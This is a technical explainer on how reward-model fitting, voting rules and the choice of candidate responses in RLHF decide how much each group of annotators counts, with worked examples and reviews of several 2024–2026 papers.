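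The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO on what appears to be the same test. The gaps between clusters also look noisy. Random clusters should behave almost like a single set of running statistics, but their gaps are 18.4 and 10.1 points.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to write book reviews and to describe the next song a user would play. Two language models used as judges chose P-GRPO's book reviews over GRPO's 67–75% of the time, but chose its song descriptions only 50–56% of the time.

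The film task rewarded correct predictions on the same scale for everyone, and the prompts described the user, so the model could give different people different answers. These experiments therefore don't test a compromise between people who disagree. A developer who needs one answer for everybody would still have to decide how much each group's standard deviation should count.

### Multiplying rewards instead of adding them

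Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, describe multi-party RLHF, which learns a separate reward for each party and then chooses a single policy for everyone. A party can be a person or a group with a shared interest. The method can maximise the average reward across parties, the reward of the worst-off party, or Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the parties' rewards.

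Zhong and colleagues' proofs assume that the parties' reward parameters are all roughly the same size. This rules out extreme differences in scale but doesn't establish that the units are comparable. They also weight the parties equally and describe this as a normative choice.

Nash welfare multiplies the parties' rewards, so changing the units of one party's rewards doesn't change which response wins. Doubling them, for example, doubles the product for every response. But this method needs positive numbers and a meaningful zero point, which comparisons can't provide. Zhong and colleagues therefore add a fixed constant to every reward, and they acknowledge that a different constant may select a different policy.

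Suppose one response has fitted rewards of 7 and 0 for two parties, and another has rewards of 2 for both. With a constant of 1, the products are 8 × 1 = 8 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the balanced response wins. With a constant of 2, the products are 18 and 16, so the other response wins. Adding a constant also makes the result depend on units again. If the first party became three times as consistent, its fitted rewards would triple but the constant would stay at 1. The products would then be 22 and 21, so the balanced response would lose.

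One solution is to measure each party's gain over its worst response instead of adding a constant. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions this version, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Changing a party's units or zero point no longer affects the result. But which response is worst depends on the pool. With a, b and c, the product of the two groups' gains is 4 × 3 = 12 for a and 2 × 5 = 10 for b. After adding d, it is 10 × 3 = 30 for a and 8 × 5 = 40 for b, so d again reverses the result.

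Park and colleagues use a family of rules that ranges from taking the lowest reward, through taking the average, to taking the highest. They assume that everyone's rewards lie within the same bounds. But one person's rewards might span that whole interval and another's only a tenth of it, so changing one person's units can still change the outcome.

### Using only the order of the rewards

A developer can avoid the problem of units by using each reward model only to rank responses. Annotators then don't get more weight for choosing carefully or having strong preferences.

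*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes doing this each time a model answers a prompt. The model writes a varied set of candidate responses, a "jury" of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Each juror's reward model is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, so the developer can easily add jurors as society's values change. Choice noise still affects how accurately the developer can estimate a juror's ranking, but not how much the ranking counts.

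Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-choice votes. Its advantage here is that adding near-copies of a response, which language models often produce, doesn't change the outcome. Adding a different response can still change the winner. Suppose 40% of jurors rank three responses x, y, z, another 35% rank them z, y, x, and the remaining 25% rank them y, x, z. With only x and y, y wins by 60% to 40%. If z is added, y is eliminated first, and x then beats z by 65% to 35%.

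The voting rule also affects which response wins. Freedman simulated jurors with the values of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and asked juries of 30 to choose responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When jurors came from all three centuries, instant-runoff voting and Borda's rule usually picked different responses on two of the three questions. The simulation doesn't show how often the two rules would pick different responses for real annotators.

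Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three responses, under any rule that always produces a consistent ranking and respects unanimous preferences, either one person decides everything or the order of two responses can depend on how people rank others. Majority votes between pairs avoid both problems, but they can produce cycles instead of a consistent ranking.

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) use the largest possible pool, comparing each policy with all possible policies rather than ranking a handful of responses. They measure the fraction of all policies that an agent likes less than a given policy, and adapt voting rules to use these fractions. One of these rules, max-quantile, chooses a policy that makes the lowest fraction across agents as high as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that every agent prefers to at least 36.8% of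 all policies, however many agents there are.

In a simulation, an inspector looked after five warehouses, and a different agent cared about each one. The agents measured their losses on scales that differed by up to a factor of 20. Maximising total reward almost ignored one agent and gave a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means all agents did equally well. Max-quantile gave 0.02. But the researchers measured how well each agent did relative to its own best and worst outcomes, which already assumes that differences in scale are meaningless. If some agents really had 20 times as much at stake, favouring them might have been correct.

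Even the set of all policies depends on which responses are available. For a single prompt, a policy is a mixture of responses, such as a 70% of the time and b 30% of the time. Under the version of Borda's rule in *Policy Aggregation*, the best policy for Groups A and B writes b 44% of the time when a, b and c are available. Adding d raises this to 67%, even though the best policy still never writes d. Many of the possible policies now include d, which makes b look better to Group A by comparison.

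Applying the method to a language model would raise the sampling problem again. Alamdari and colleagues estimated the fractions from 500,000 random policies, even though each warehouse could be in only three conditions. A prompt has vastly more possible responses, so the developer would have to decide which ones to sample.

Another solution is to keep the rewards separate. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer that response. The developer tunes a separate policy on each reward function, then lets users choose between policies, shows them several answers, or picks a policy at random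 according to the weights.

This gives groups their headcount share without adding anyone's utilities, and it works even if the developer doesn't know which annotator made which choice. The number of reward functions needed grows only in proportion to one divided by the permitted error. However, that error is the squared difference between the share of annotators and the share of reward functions that prefer a given reply, averaged over pairs the original model writes. In the earlier example of the grieving user, only about 8% of pairs contained one religious and one secular reply, and 40% of annotators wanted the religious one. If every reward function preferred secular replies, the squared error on those pairs would be 0.16, but they would add only 0.013 to the average. A set of reward functions could look well calibrated and still leave out the religious group.

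The table shows how the simpler rules treat Groups A and B:

| Rule | What sets each group's influence | Without d | With d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add raw rewards | Choice noise | Tie | Tie |
| Divide by range | Best and worst responses in the pool | a by 0.1 | b by 0.2 |
| Divide by standard deviation | All responses in the pool and their frequencies | a by 0.25 | b by 0.59 |
| Average win rates | Comparators, and choice noise | a by 0.02 | b by 0.08 |
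| Multiply gains from worst response | Worst response in the pool | a, 12 to 10 | b, 40 to 30 |
| Count responses ranked below (ties count half) | Responses ranked between a and b | Tie | b by 0.5 |
| Majority vote between a and b | Headcount | Tie | Tie |

### The case for and against normalising

The main argument for normalising is that nobody should gain influence just because their rewards are large. Large rewards may come from careful reading or a long record of one-sided choices rather than from strong preferences. A developer who knows nothing about how much people care may reasonably treat everyone's range of rewards as equal.

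Normalising also stops annotators who give numerical ratings from gaining influence by doubling all their scores. It doesn't stop them from misreporting their ratings of individual responses. In the pool of a, b and c, if Group B pretended to dislike a as much as c, b would win by 0.5 under range normalisation.

The argument against range normalisation is that it removes real differences in stakes. Suppose a user asks about a common medicine, and 49% of people take another drug that interacts with it. They gain 8 units of utility from an answer that includes a warning. The other 51% prefer a shorter answer without the warning, but only by 0.2 units. If these are the only two responses in the pool, range normalisation gives every person's preference the same weight, so the shorter answer wins even though the people who need the warning have about 38 times as much at stake in total.

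Normalising can also amplify noise. An annotator who clicks at random will usually have small, meaningless differences between their fitted rewards, which have little effect on a sum of raw rewards. If those rewards span 0.2 units and a careful annotator's span 4, dividing each annotator's rewards by their range gives both annotators the same influence.

A possible compromise is to use the same divisor for all of an annotator's prompts instead of a new one for each prompt. Someone who cares a lot about medical advice and little about jokes would then keep that difference, and a single odd response would have less effect on their influence. Calculating the divisor from a pool fixed in advance would also stop it from drifting during training. But this still assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake overall, which is wrong if some people depend on the model's answers far more than others.

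## Fixed, random and reweighted candidate pools

Developers can stop annotators' influence from drifting by fixing the candidate pool in advance. They can also draw the pool at random from an announced source, reweight the comparisons after collecting them, or switch to a training method that is less sensitive to the pool. With each remedy, the developer still makes some decisions about annotators' influence.

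### Showing everyone the same pool

When annotators see different responses, two people with identical tastes can have different amounts of influence. If both have the rewards of Group A in the earlier example but only one sees response d, range normalisation gives the person who doesn't see it 2.5 times as much influence as the person who does. With a fixed pool, people with the same tastes and choice noise always have the same exchange rate.

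The author of the pool still affects how much people with different tastes count, for example by deciding whether to include a response that one group hates. But the author makes this decision once, and anyone who reads the published pool can object to it.

A fixed pool also becomes less useful as models improve, because comparisons with much weaker old responses reveal little about how someone would choose between two new ones. Annotators who think the old responses are nearly as good as the new ones therefore keep their influence, while those who see a big improvement lose most of theirs. Munos and colleagues argue that developers have to learn a new reward model after each round of training, because the model now writes different responses. Replacing only part of the pool at a time would help, since some comparisons would then link old responses to new ones.

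### Anchor labels

Instead of fixing the responses, a developer can fix the standards for judging them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses two thresholds, which sort responses into bad, normal and good. The noise is then

(upper threshold − lower threshold) / (z for the lower threshold − z for the upper threshold),

where z converts the share of judgements that pass a threshold into a distance on the normal curve. In the earlier example, 84% of judgements passed the lower threshold and the noise was 1. If only 69% had passed it, the noise would have been 2.

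In principle this gives a scale that doesn't depend on the other responses in the pool. The paper's experiments don't quite achieve this, because the datasets had no such labels and the researchers had to construct them. They scored every response with an existing reward model or a language model acting as a judge, then set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores in the training data. "Good" therefore meant better than most of the pool. Suppose a pool has 100 responses with scores from 1 to 100, and the top 20% count as good. A response must then score above 80. Adding 100 responses that all score below 20 lowers that threshold to 60.

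Labels from the DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge improved some predictions. With a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, they raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to 80.4%. Accuracy on a second test, PPE-P, fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.2%. Some of the RewardBench gain may come from the judge's ability to recognize good answers rather than from a better scale. The method also fits one scale for all annotators, so it doesn't show whether anchor labels can put different people's rewards in the same units. For that, annotators themselves would have to judge responses against the thresholds, ideally using the same examples of each standard.

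### Drawing from a declared source

A developer who picks responses one at a time can unintentionally favour one group of annotators, for instance by rejecting answers that seem clumsy. If the developer instead announces a source in advance, such as one named model at temperature 1, and uses whatever it generates, they no longer have this discretion and outsiders can repeat the procedure.

However, the skew of the source remains. In the medical example, only the 40% of annotators who like short answers rank the clumsy ones (e and f) between the medium answer (b) and the long one (a). Here are two possible sources:

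| | a | b | c | d | e | f | Weights of the 60% and the 40% | Higher Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 53% and 47% | a |
| Clumsy model | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 33% and 67% | b |

Choosing the model therefore settles which answer wins, even though nobody picked an individual response.

With a small random pool, the outcome depends partly on which responses are drawn. If the careful model writes four responses and the developer reuses them for every annotator, there is a 34% chance that at least one is clumsy. A pool of a, b, c and d gives the 60% their headcount share, and a wins. If e is drawn instead of d, the 60%'s weight falls to 43%, and b wins. Drawing new responses for every comparison avoids this, but annotators then see different pools, which makes their scales harder to compare.

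Some theory supports drawing candidate responses from the reference policy, a case that Gölz and colleagues left open. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) cites a later proof by Oko and colleagues for a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. If both responses in every pair come independently from the reference policy, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to how consistently people choose, instead of exponentially. This limits the loss in average utility, but a group will still rarely see the kind of response it prefers if the reference policy rarely produces it.

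### Reweighting comparisons afterwards

A developer who has already collected comparisons from a skewed source can correct for the skew with importance weighting. This means choosing a target distribution T and multiplying each comparison of y and y′ in the fit by

T(y) · T(y′) / (D(y) · D(y′)),

where D is the distribution that produced the data. With enough data, the fit is then the same as if the developer had sampled from T.

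Suppose a model answers a grieving user with a religious reply 4% of the time, and the developer wants the fit to treat 40% of replies as religious. These are the weights:

| Pair | Share of the data | Share under the target | Weight of each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two secular replies | 92.2% | 36% | 0.39 |
| One of each | 7.7% | 48% | 6.25 |
| Two religious replies | 0.16% | 16% | 100 |

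Reweighting makes the result depend heavily on a few comparisons. A set of 1,000 comparisons would contain only one or two pairs of religious replies, and each would count as much as 256 pairs of secular ones. The whole set would be about as precise as 52 comparisons drawn directly from the target. Developers can cap the largest weights to reduce the noise, but this moves the result back towards the original source.

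Reweighting the candidates cannot help if the model never writes a religious reply. In that case, the developer has to generate new candidates, for example with negatively correlated sampling.

D can also be hard to determine. A developer can compute the probability that a language model will write any exact text, but for a long reply this probability is tiny and depends heavily on the wording. Weights based on it would differ greatly between replies with the same meaning. In practice the developer has to weight kinds of reply, as in the table, and someone has to decide what the kinds are.

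### Near-duplicates

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* takes up a common case of skew, in which the pool contains several versions of the same response. Its main example has three groups with the following rewards:

| | 40% of annotators | 30% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Response 2 | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Response 3 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

If all three responses are equally common, their Borda scores are 53%, 50% and 47%, so Response 1 gets the highest reward. It also has the highest average utility if everyone has the same choice noise. Adding an exact copy of Response 3 lowers Response 1's score to 51% and raises Response 2's to 53.5%, so Response 2 gets the highest reward instead. The copy doubles the number of comparisons with Response 3, which helps Response 2 because people choose it over Response 3 64% of the time, but choose Response 1 over Response 3 only 45% of the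 time.

A developer could merge exact copies before fitting, but language models more often produce paraphrases. The paper therefore sets a stronger requirement, robustness to approximate clones, which the standard fit does not meet. Under this requirement, the change in every reward from adding a response must become arbitrarily small as that response gets closer to an existing one.

The proposed repair places every response in a space where similar responses are close together. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. Suppose the space is a square and the pool has responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. If the developer adds a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1), the copy's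 weight is 39.5% and the original's falls to 2.5%, while the weights of the other two fall only slightly, to 34% and 24%.

The reweighted fit ranks responses by their weighted win rates, which are Borda scores with these weights in place of the comparison distribution. The paper proves that the method is robust to approximate clones if there is enough data to know the true choice rate for every pair and people's rewards change smoothly across the space. The second condition can fail when a small change in wording matters a lot. For example, many text-comparison tools score two medical answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug as almost identical, but annotators who notice the dose will rate them very differently.

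The paper also includes an experiment in which the language model GPT-4o mini answered the prompt "Describe Paris" with descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. The model also played three groups of annotators, whose tastes follow the same pattern as in the table, with romance, art and food as Responses 1, 2 and 3. For instance, the 40% group really liked romance, was mildly interested in art and was very uninterested in food. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons, then another 1,000 with "restaurants" as a fourth topic. Food and restaurants are nearly the same topic, so this raised food's share of the descriptions from a third to a half.

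An ordinary reward model gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With the reweighted fit, the average rewards barely changed between the two datasets. The language model wrote a new description each time, so no description appeared in more than one comparison. This is closer to real preference data than what the proof assumes. But the researchers simulated the annotators and chose the topics to produce the effect. They say they don't know how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice, and that ordinary answers to this prompt may be more evenly balanced.

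### What counts as a duplicate

The method needs a measure of similarity. For the Paris experiment, the researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and reduced it to 1,500 dimensions. They also had to choose which region of this space counts as the set of possible responses. They used a unit cube, though they noted that much of it may not correspond to any reasonable answer. The reweighted fit also ranked romance first when they used a second, narrower region.

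These choices can change how much each group's preferences count. In the medical pool with equal numbers of a, b, e and f, the effective weights are 33% for the people who like thorough answers and 67% for those who like short ones. If the embedding treats the clumsy answers e and f as a single response, a, b and the pair each get a third of the weight. The effective weights become 43% and 57%, and b still wins. They don't return to the headcount shares of 60% and 40%, because still only one group ranks a clumsy answer between b and a. If the embedding instead reflects mainly the quality of the writing, a and b are also near-copies of each other. All four responses then have the same weight, and the effective weights stay at 33% and 67%.

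Region weights can also give a strange response too much influence. Suppose ten ordinary responses lie close together in one corner of a square and a bizarre one lies in the opposite corner. The bizarre response gets about half the total weight, and the other ten share the rest. Anyone who ranks it between two contested responses then gains a lot of influence over those two. A developer can avoid this by filtering out nonsense responses first, but that restores some of the discretion the method was supposed to remove.

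### When the sampling can change the ranking

A developer might prefer to know whether sampling matters for a particular pool before trying to correct it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, give a test for Identity Preference Optimization, or IPO. This method trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model or the Bradley–Terry assumption. Its ideal result has a simple formula:

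new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(β × Borda score of y).

The comparison distribution affects the result only through the Borda scores, so the rule for effective weights applies here too. With β = 5, IPO multiplies the odds of a relative to b by about 1.3 in the equal pool of a, b, c and d. In the pool of a, b, e and f, it multiplies the odds of b relative to a by about 2.1.

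In the second pool, response a would beat each of the others in a majority vote, but IPO favours b. Chen and colleagues prove that no single comparison distribution avoids this problem for all possible preferences. They also prove that if one response beats all the others by majority, some distribution will put it first. In this pool, drawing e and f less than a fifth of the time is enough to put a first. To choose such a distribution, the developer has to know people's preferences before deciding how to collect them, although a pilot study could help. A developer who chooses a distribution to put the majority winner first is also choosing headcount as the benchmark.

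For any set of three or more responses, Chen and colleagues construct preferences that have a consistent majority ranking, yet the choice of comparison distribution can put the best response in any position except last. It can't come last because it wins at least half of its comparisons, and the average win rate across the pool is exactly half.

Sampling won't reverse any IPO ranking if preferences are strongly transitive. This means that whenever the majority ranks x above y and y above z, the share of people who choose x over z is at least as large as the share who choose x over y and the share who choose y over z. Any population that fits a Bradley–Terry model meets this condition. So does the pool of a, b, c and d, where every pair splits 60–40. The pool of a, b, e and f does not, because 60% of people choose a over e but everyone chooses b over e. Developers with enough judgements of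 each pair can check whether the condition holds.

Sampling can still change the size of the gaps. Suppose everyone assigns a reward of 2 to the best response, 1 to the second and −3 to a poor one. With β = 10, if the poor response makes up 90% of the draws, IPO multiplies the odds of the best response relative to the second by about 1.4. If the poor response makes up only 10% and the other two are equally common, the factor is about 8. As before, comparisons with a much worse response barely separate the two better ones. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that drawing more of the preferred responses can make the trained model's responses less varied.

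### Sampling from the model in training

On-policy sampling, which collects new comparisons from each version of the model, keeps the candidate pool up to date, but it also lets the result of one round change annotators' weights in the next.

Chen and colleagues study a loop in which a fraction λ of the candidates comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. The reference policy also mixes two sources, the latest model and the original one, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on the latest model.

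Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy. Two thirds of people then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z and two thirds prefer z to x. In the balanced outcome, the model writes each response a third of the time. But if α = 0.5, this balance is unstable whenever β × λ is more than 9. A model that starts slightly off balance then keeps circling around it, so its most common response changes over time, and so does the group that gets its first choice. This happens when β is above 9 if all the candidates come from the current model, and when β is above 18 if half come from a fixed source. The loop is guaranteed to settle down if β × λ is below about 3.4, by another of the paper's theorems, but neither result covers the range in between.

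If preferences are strongly transitive and the reference policy is always the latest model (α = 1), the loop ends with the model writing only the top response. In the pool of a, b, c and d, the model would eventually write a every time, even though 40% of people rank it last. A smaller α prevents complete collapse, but the model can still nearly collapse if optimization is strong and most candidates come from the current model. Annotators would then see almost nothing but versions of a, and their comparisons would reveal little about who wanted something else.

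To test these results, Chen and colleagues used scores from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they picked a quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a choice probability. This gave 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with strongly transitive ones. They ran the loop for 3,000 rounds on each set. Raising α or β × λ made the cyclic cases oscillate more on average and the transitive ones collapse further.

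The researchers calculated these results with the formula and didn't train any language models. The cycles came partly from the method, which could compare one pair on correctness and the next on verbosity. The experiment shows that the loop behaves as predicted on preferences more varied than those in the proofs, but it doesn't show how often real training runs oscillate. Chen and colleagues find similar patterns for direct preference optimisation. The practical advice for both methods is to mix in candidates from a fixed source, keep the original model as part of the reference, and optimise less strongly in each round.

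### Using win rates directly

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which compares responses in pairs instead of giving each one a single score. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people would choose the first. The language model then learns a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy.

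With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the predicted win rate for a pair equals the true one, however often that pair appears in the data. The developer can also keep the preference model between rounds and add new comparisons.

In the example with the copied response, a model trained by Nash learning with no drift penalty produces Responses 1 and 3 about 42% of the time each and Response 2 about 15%. Adding a copy of Response 3 divides its 42% between the two versions. In the medical example, the model always produces response a with either pool, because a beats every other response 60–40. The 40% who like short answers then get nothing they want, so a result that is less sensitive to the pool isn't necessarily fairer to a minority.

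Nash learning partly accounts for how much people care, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. In the earlier drug interaction example, 51% of people slightly prefer an answer without a warning. If everyone has a choice noise of 1, these people choose almost at random, so the answer with the warning wins 72% of comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues use this fact to limit how bad the outcome can be. They prove that the best average utility available within the drift limit is at most

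(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times the average utility under Nash learning. Utilities here lie between 0 and 1, and β is how consistently people choose. The proof starts from the fact that the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Win rates follow utilities closely enough that a policy with far lower average utility couldn't manage this. If people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of cases, the limit is about 2.34. At the slightly higher consistency in the earlier examples it is about 2.5, compared with 6.4 for a standard fit without a drift penalty.

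No method can guarantee a better ratio for every population if each annotator makes only one comparison. The guarantee also holds for any reference policy and any way of drawing pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing. Standard RLHF has no comparable guarantee when sampling is skewed.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the pool matters again. In the earlier example where the standard fit ranked Y above X, 71% of choices would favour X in a direct comparison, and Nash learning would use that figure. But X and Y each made up only 0.65% of the draws, so only about one comparison in 12,000 would pair them. Under Gölz and colleagues' error bound, halving the frequency of the rarest response roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same precision.

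The preference model also has to extrapolate win rates to responses that never appear in the data, just as a reward model has to extrapolate rewards. The limit of 2.34 is relative to the best policy close to the reference, so it guarantees little to a group whose preferred responses the reference policy almost never produces.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on a summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version beat a model trained with standard RLHF about 60% of the time. They warn that the comparison isn't fair because the two methods used different learned models. An experiment with one judge also can't show how groups of people would fare.

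### Different answers for different groups

A single policy for everyone can do well on average and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey and colleagues extend Nash learning to systems that have some information about their users. The developer names the groups in advance, and one person can belong to several, such as parents and coffee experts. For each group, the algorithm maintains a set of probabilities for the responses. A user gets a weighted mixture of the probabilities for all the groups they belong to, and each comparison they make updates the probabilities for all of those groups.

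With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, relative to the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the drift limit allows the model to write it every time, the group's average utility approaches the best possible. But if comparisons come from a random sample of users, a group that makes up 1% of users needs about 20 times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 20%.

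The algorithm can choose pairs by uniform querying, where every pair is equally likely, or by adaptive querying, where the first response comes from the current policy and the second is equally likely to be any of the others. Adaptive querying concentrates comparisons on responses the model is likely to give. For m responses and a given precision, the number of comparisons in the proof grows with m − 1 under adaptive querying, instead of m(m − 1)/2 under uniform querying. With 20 responses, these factors are 19 and 190.

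Adaptive querying would normally change the weights as the policy changes. The algorithm prevents this through a form of importance weighting: it divides each result by the probability that it would ask about that pair. This works because the algorithm knows this probability exactly and the uniform second draw gives every pair some chance of appearing.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, then used the ratings of people held out from training to measure how well each policy served six overlapping groups. A second test used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing 16 personas. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, which is the group's average rating under its best single policy divided by its average rating under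 the learned policy, so lower is better.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning, adaptive querying | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Groupwise learning, uniform querying | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every response equally often, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Most of the improvement comes from treating groups separately, and adaptive querying adds only a little. Both methods that learned one policy for everyone did worse by this measure than serving the four coffees at random. These methods raised the average rating across the population but lowered it for several groups.

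The experiments have some limitations. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data, partly to include groups with unusual tastes. They also treated the ratings as utilities comparable between people. All the policies, including the benchmarks, had to stay fairly close to an equal mixture, which helps keep the ratios near 1.

Distortion also compares a policy only with other policies that choose from the same responses. If every coffee in the test had been a dark roast, people who like light roasts could have had a distortion of 1 and still disliked everything they drank.

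## Checking a dataset for hidden reweighting

A list of chosen and rejected responses doesn't show how much weight each group of annotators had, but with a few extra records someone can work this out and often identify which candidates are responsible. The audit below is for a pooled reward model. A developer could run it privately or share the records so that an outsider could.

### Keeping the right records

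For each prompt, the auditor needs the candidate responses, the probability of drawing each pair, an identifier for each annotator and a way to group annotators. The records should include pairs that the developer later deleted, because filters often remove pairs that annotators disagree on. If nobody recorded the probabilities, the pair frequencies in the raw data are a reasonable substitute, but the frequencies after filtering may not be.

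A dataset of pairwise choices may not reveal annotators' effective weights unless it includes annotator identifiers. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations that choose between six language models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and 40% rank them in reverse. The second consists of ten equal groups with ten different rankings. In both populations, 60% of people prefer the alphabetically earlier model in every pair, so the two datasets look the same without identifiers. But if all six models are equally common, the people who prefer a to f have an effective weight of 60% on that pair in the first population and 73% in the second.

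Annotator identifiers help less when each person judges only one pair. The auditor can still group people by recorded characteristics such as age or country, but Gölz and colleagues see no hope of clustering unlabelled users by preference when each provides a single comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. Those results rely on simplified models of preference and many annotators, so a real audit would probably need more comparisons from each person.

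### Finding contested pairs and computing weights

The next step is to find pairs that different groups rank in opposite orders, which is unreliable when the groups are small. If 7 of a group's 10 members choose response a, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If two groups of ten are both indifferent between the responses in every pair, their majorities will still disagree on about 28% of pairs by chance. An auditor can guard against this by using half of each group to find contested pairs and the other half to measure the weights.

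For each contested pair, a group's pull towards a is

Σ D(z) · [P(a over z) − P(b over z)],

where D(z) is the probability of drawing comparator z and both win rates come from that group alone. This gives the same answer as adding up the responses ranked between a and b, but doesn't require anyone's full ranking. In the medical example with equal numbers of a, b, e and f, the people who like short answers prefer b to a random draw 87.5% of the time and a only 12.5% of the time, which gives the same pull of 0.75 as before. The auditor would report their effective weight of 67% beside their headcount share of 40%.

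The result depends on how the auditor groups the annotators. If the auditor groups them by age, and every age group has the same mix of people who like thorough answers and people who like short ones, the groups will agree on every pair and the auditor will find nothing. It is therefore worth grouping annotators by their choices as well. The auditor should form these groups from choices on one set of prompts and measure their weights on another, since groups built from a set of choices will always seem to disagree about those choices.

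### Dropping, merging and reweighting candidates

To find out which candidates are responsible, the auditor removes a candidate, along with all its comparisons, and fits the reward model again. In the medical example, this gives:

| Pool, all equally common | Weights of the 60% and the 40% | Higher Borda score | Predicted share choosing a over b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, e, f | 33% and 67% | b, by 0.15 | 31% |
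| a, b, e | 43% and 57% | b, by 0.07 | 42% |
| a, b | 60% and 40% | a, by 0.10 | 60% |

Removing one clumsy answer narrows the gap, and removing both reverses the winner. The true share choosing a over b is 60% throughout.

Removing everything except the contested pair always restores the headcount shares, so their return in the last row isn't evidence of a problem. The test shows that b's win depends on e and f, but someone still has to decide whether those two clumsy answers belong in the pool.

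The auditor can merge answers or reweight comparisons to help with that decision. Merging e and f into one answer has the same effect as removing f. If clumsy answers make up only 10% of what the model writes in normal use, the auditor can reweight the comparisons to match. If a and b are equally common, the weights become 55% and 45%, and a wins.

A reversal can also happen because the top candidates were nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed the top model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that took the lead had lost to a much weaker model. An auditor should therefore also remove the same number of comparisons at random, several times, and check whether the winner changes as often. Repeated fits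 also show how much a large reward model varies between training runs.

### Influence functions

Refitting a large reward model for every candidate is expensive. An influence function estimates the effect of removing a label from a single fitted model. It uses two quantities. The gradient, g, measures how hard the label pulls on the model's parameters, and the Hessian, H, measures how firmly the whole dataset holds those parameters in place. Removing the label changes the parameters by approximately

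H⁻¹ · g.

Suppose 100 people compare a and b, and 60 choose a. The fitted reward gap is 0.405. Each vote for a adds 0.4 to the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is one minus the vote's predicted probability, and each vote for b subtracts 0.6. The Hessian is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. Removing one vote for a should therefore lower the gap by 0.4/24 = 0.0167, and refitting lowers it by 0.0168. Removing one vote for b should raise the gap by 0.025.

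The 60 votes for a have a total influence of 1, and so do the 40 votes for b in the opposite direction. The totals are equal in every such fit, whatever the size of the groups, because the best fit is the point where the pulls balance. Each group's total influence therefore can't be used as its effective weight.

Adding up the influence of all comparisons that involve one candidate is more useful, since it approximates the dropping test. In the medical example, b's reward starts 0.78 above a's. Influence functions estimate that removing f would shrink this lead to 0.36, and a refit gives about 0.3. The estimate is much less accurate for removing both e and f. It predicts roughly a tie, while a refit puts a ahead by 0.41. Influence functions are accurate for small changes, and removing both candidates eliminates five of the six pairs.

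In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's public helpfulness data. They took 15,000 comparisons, flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the result. They then looked for labels that made the model worse at predicting a separate validation set, in which the preferred responses were short and helpful. The method scored a flipped label as more harmful than an unflipped one about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other statistical methods. For labels flipped to favour flattery, the figure was 71%.

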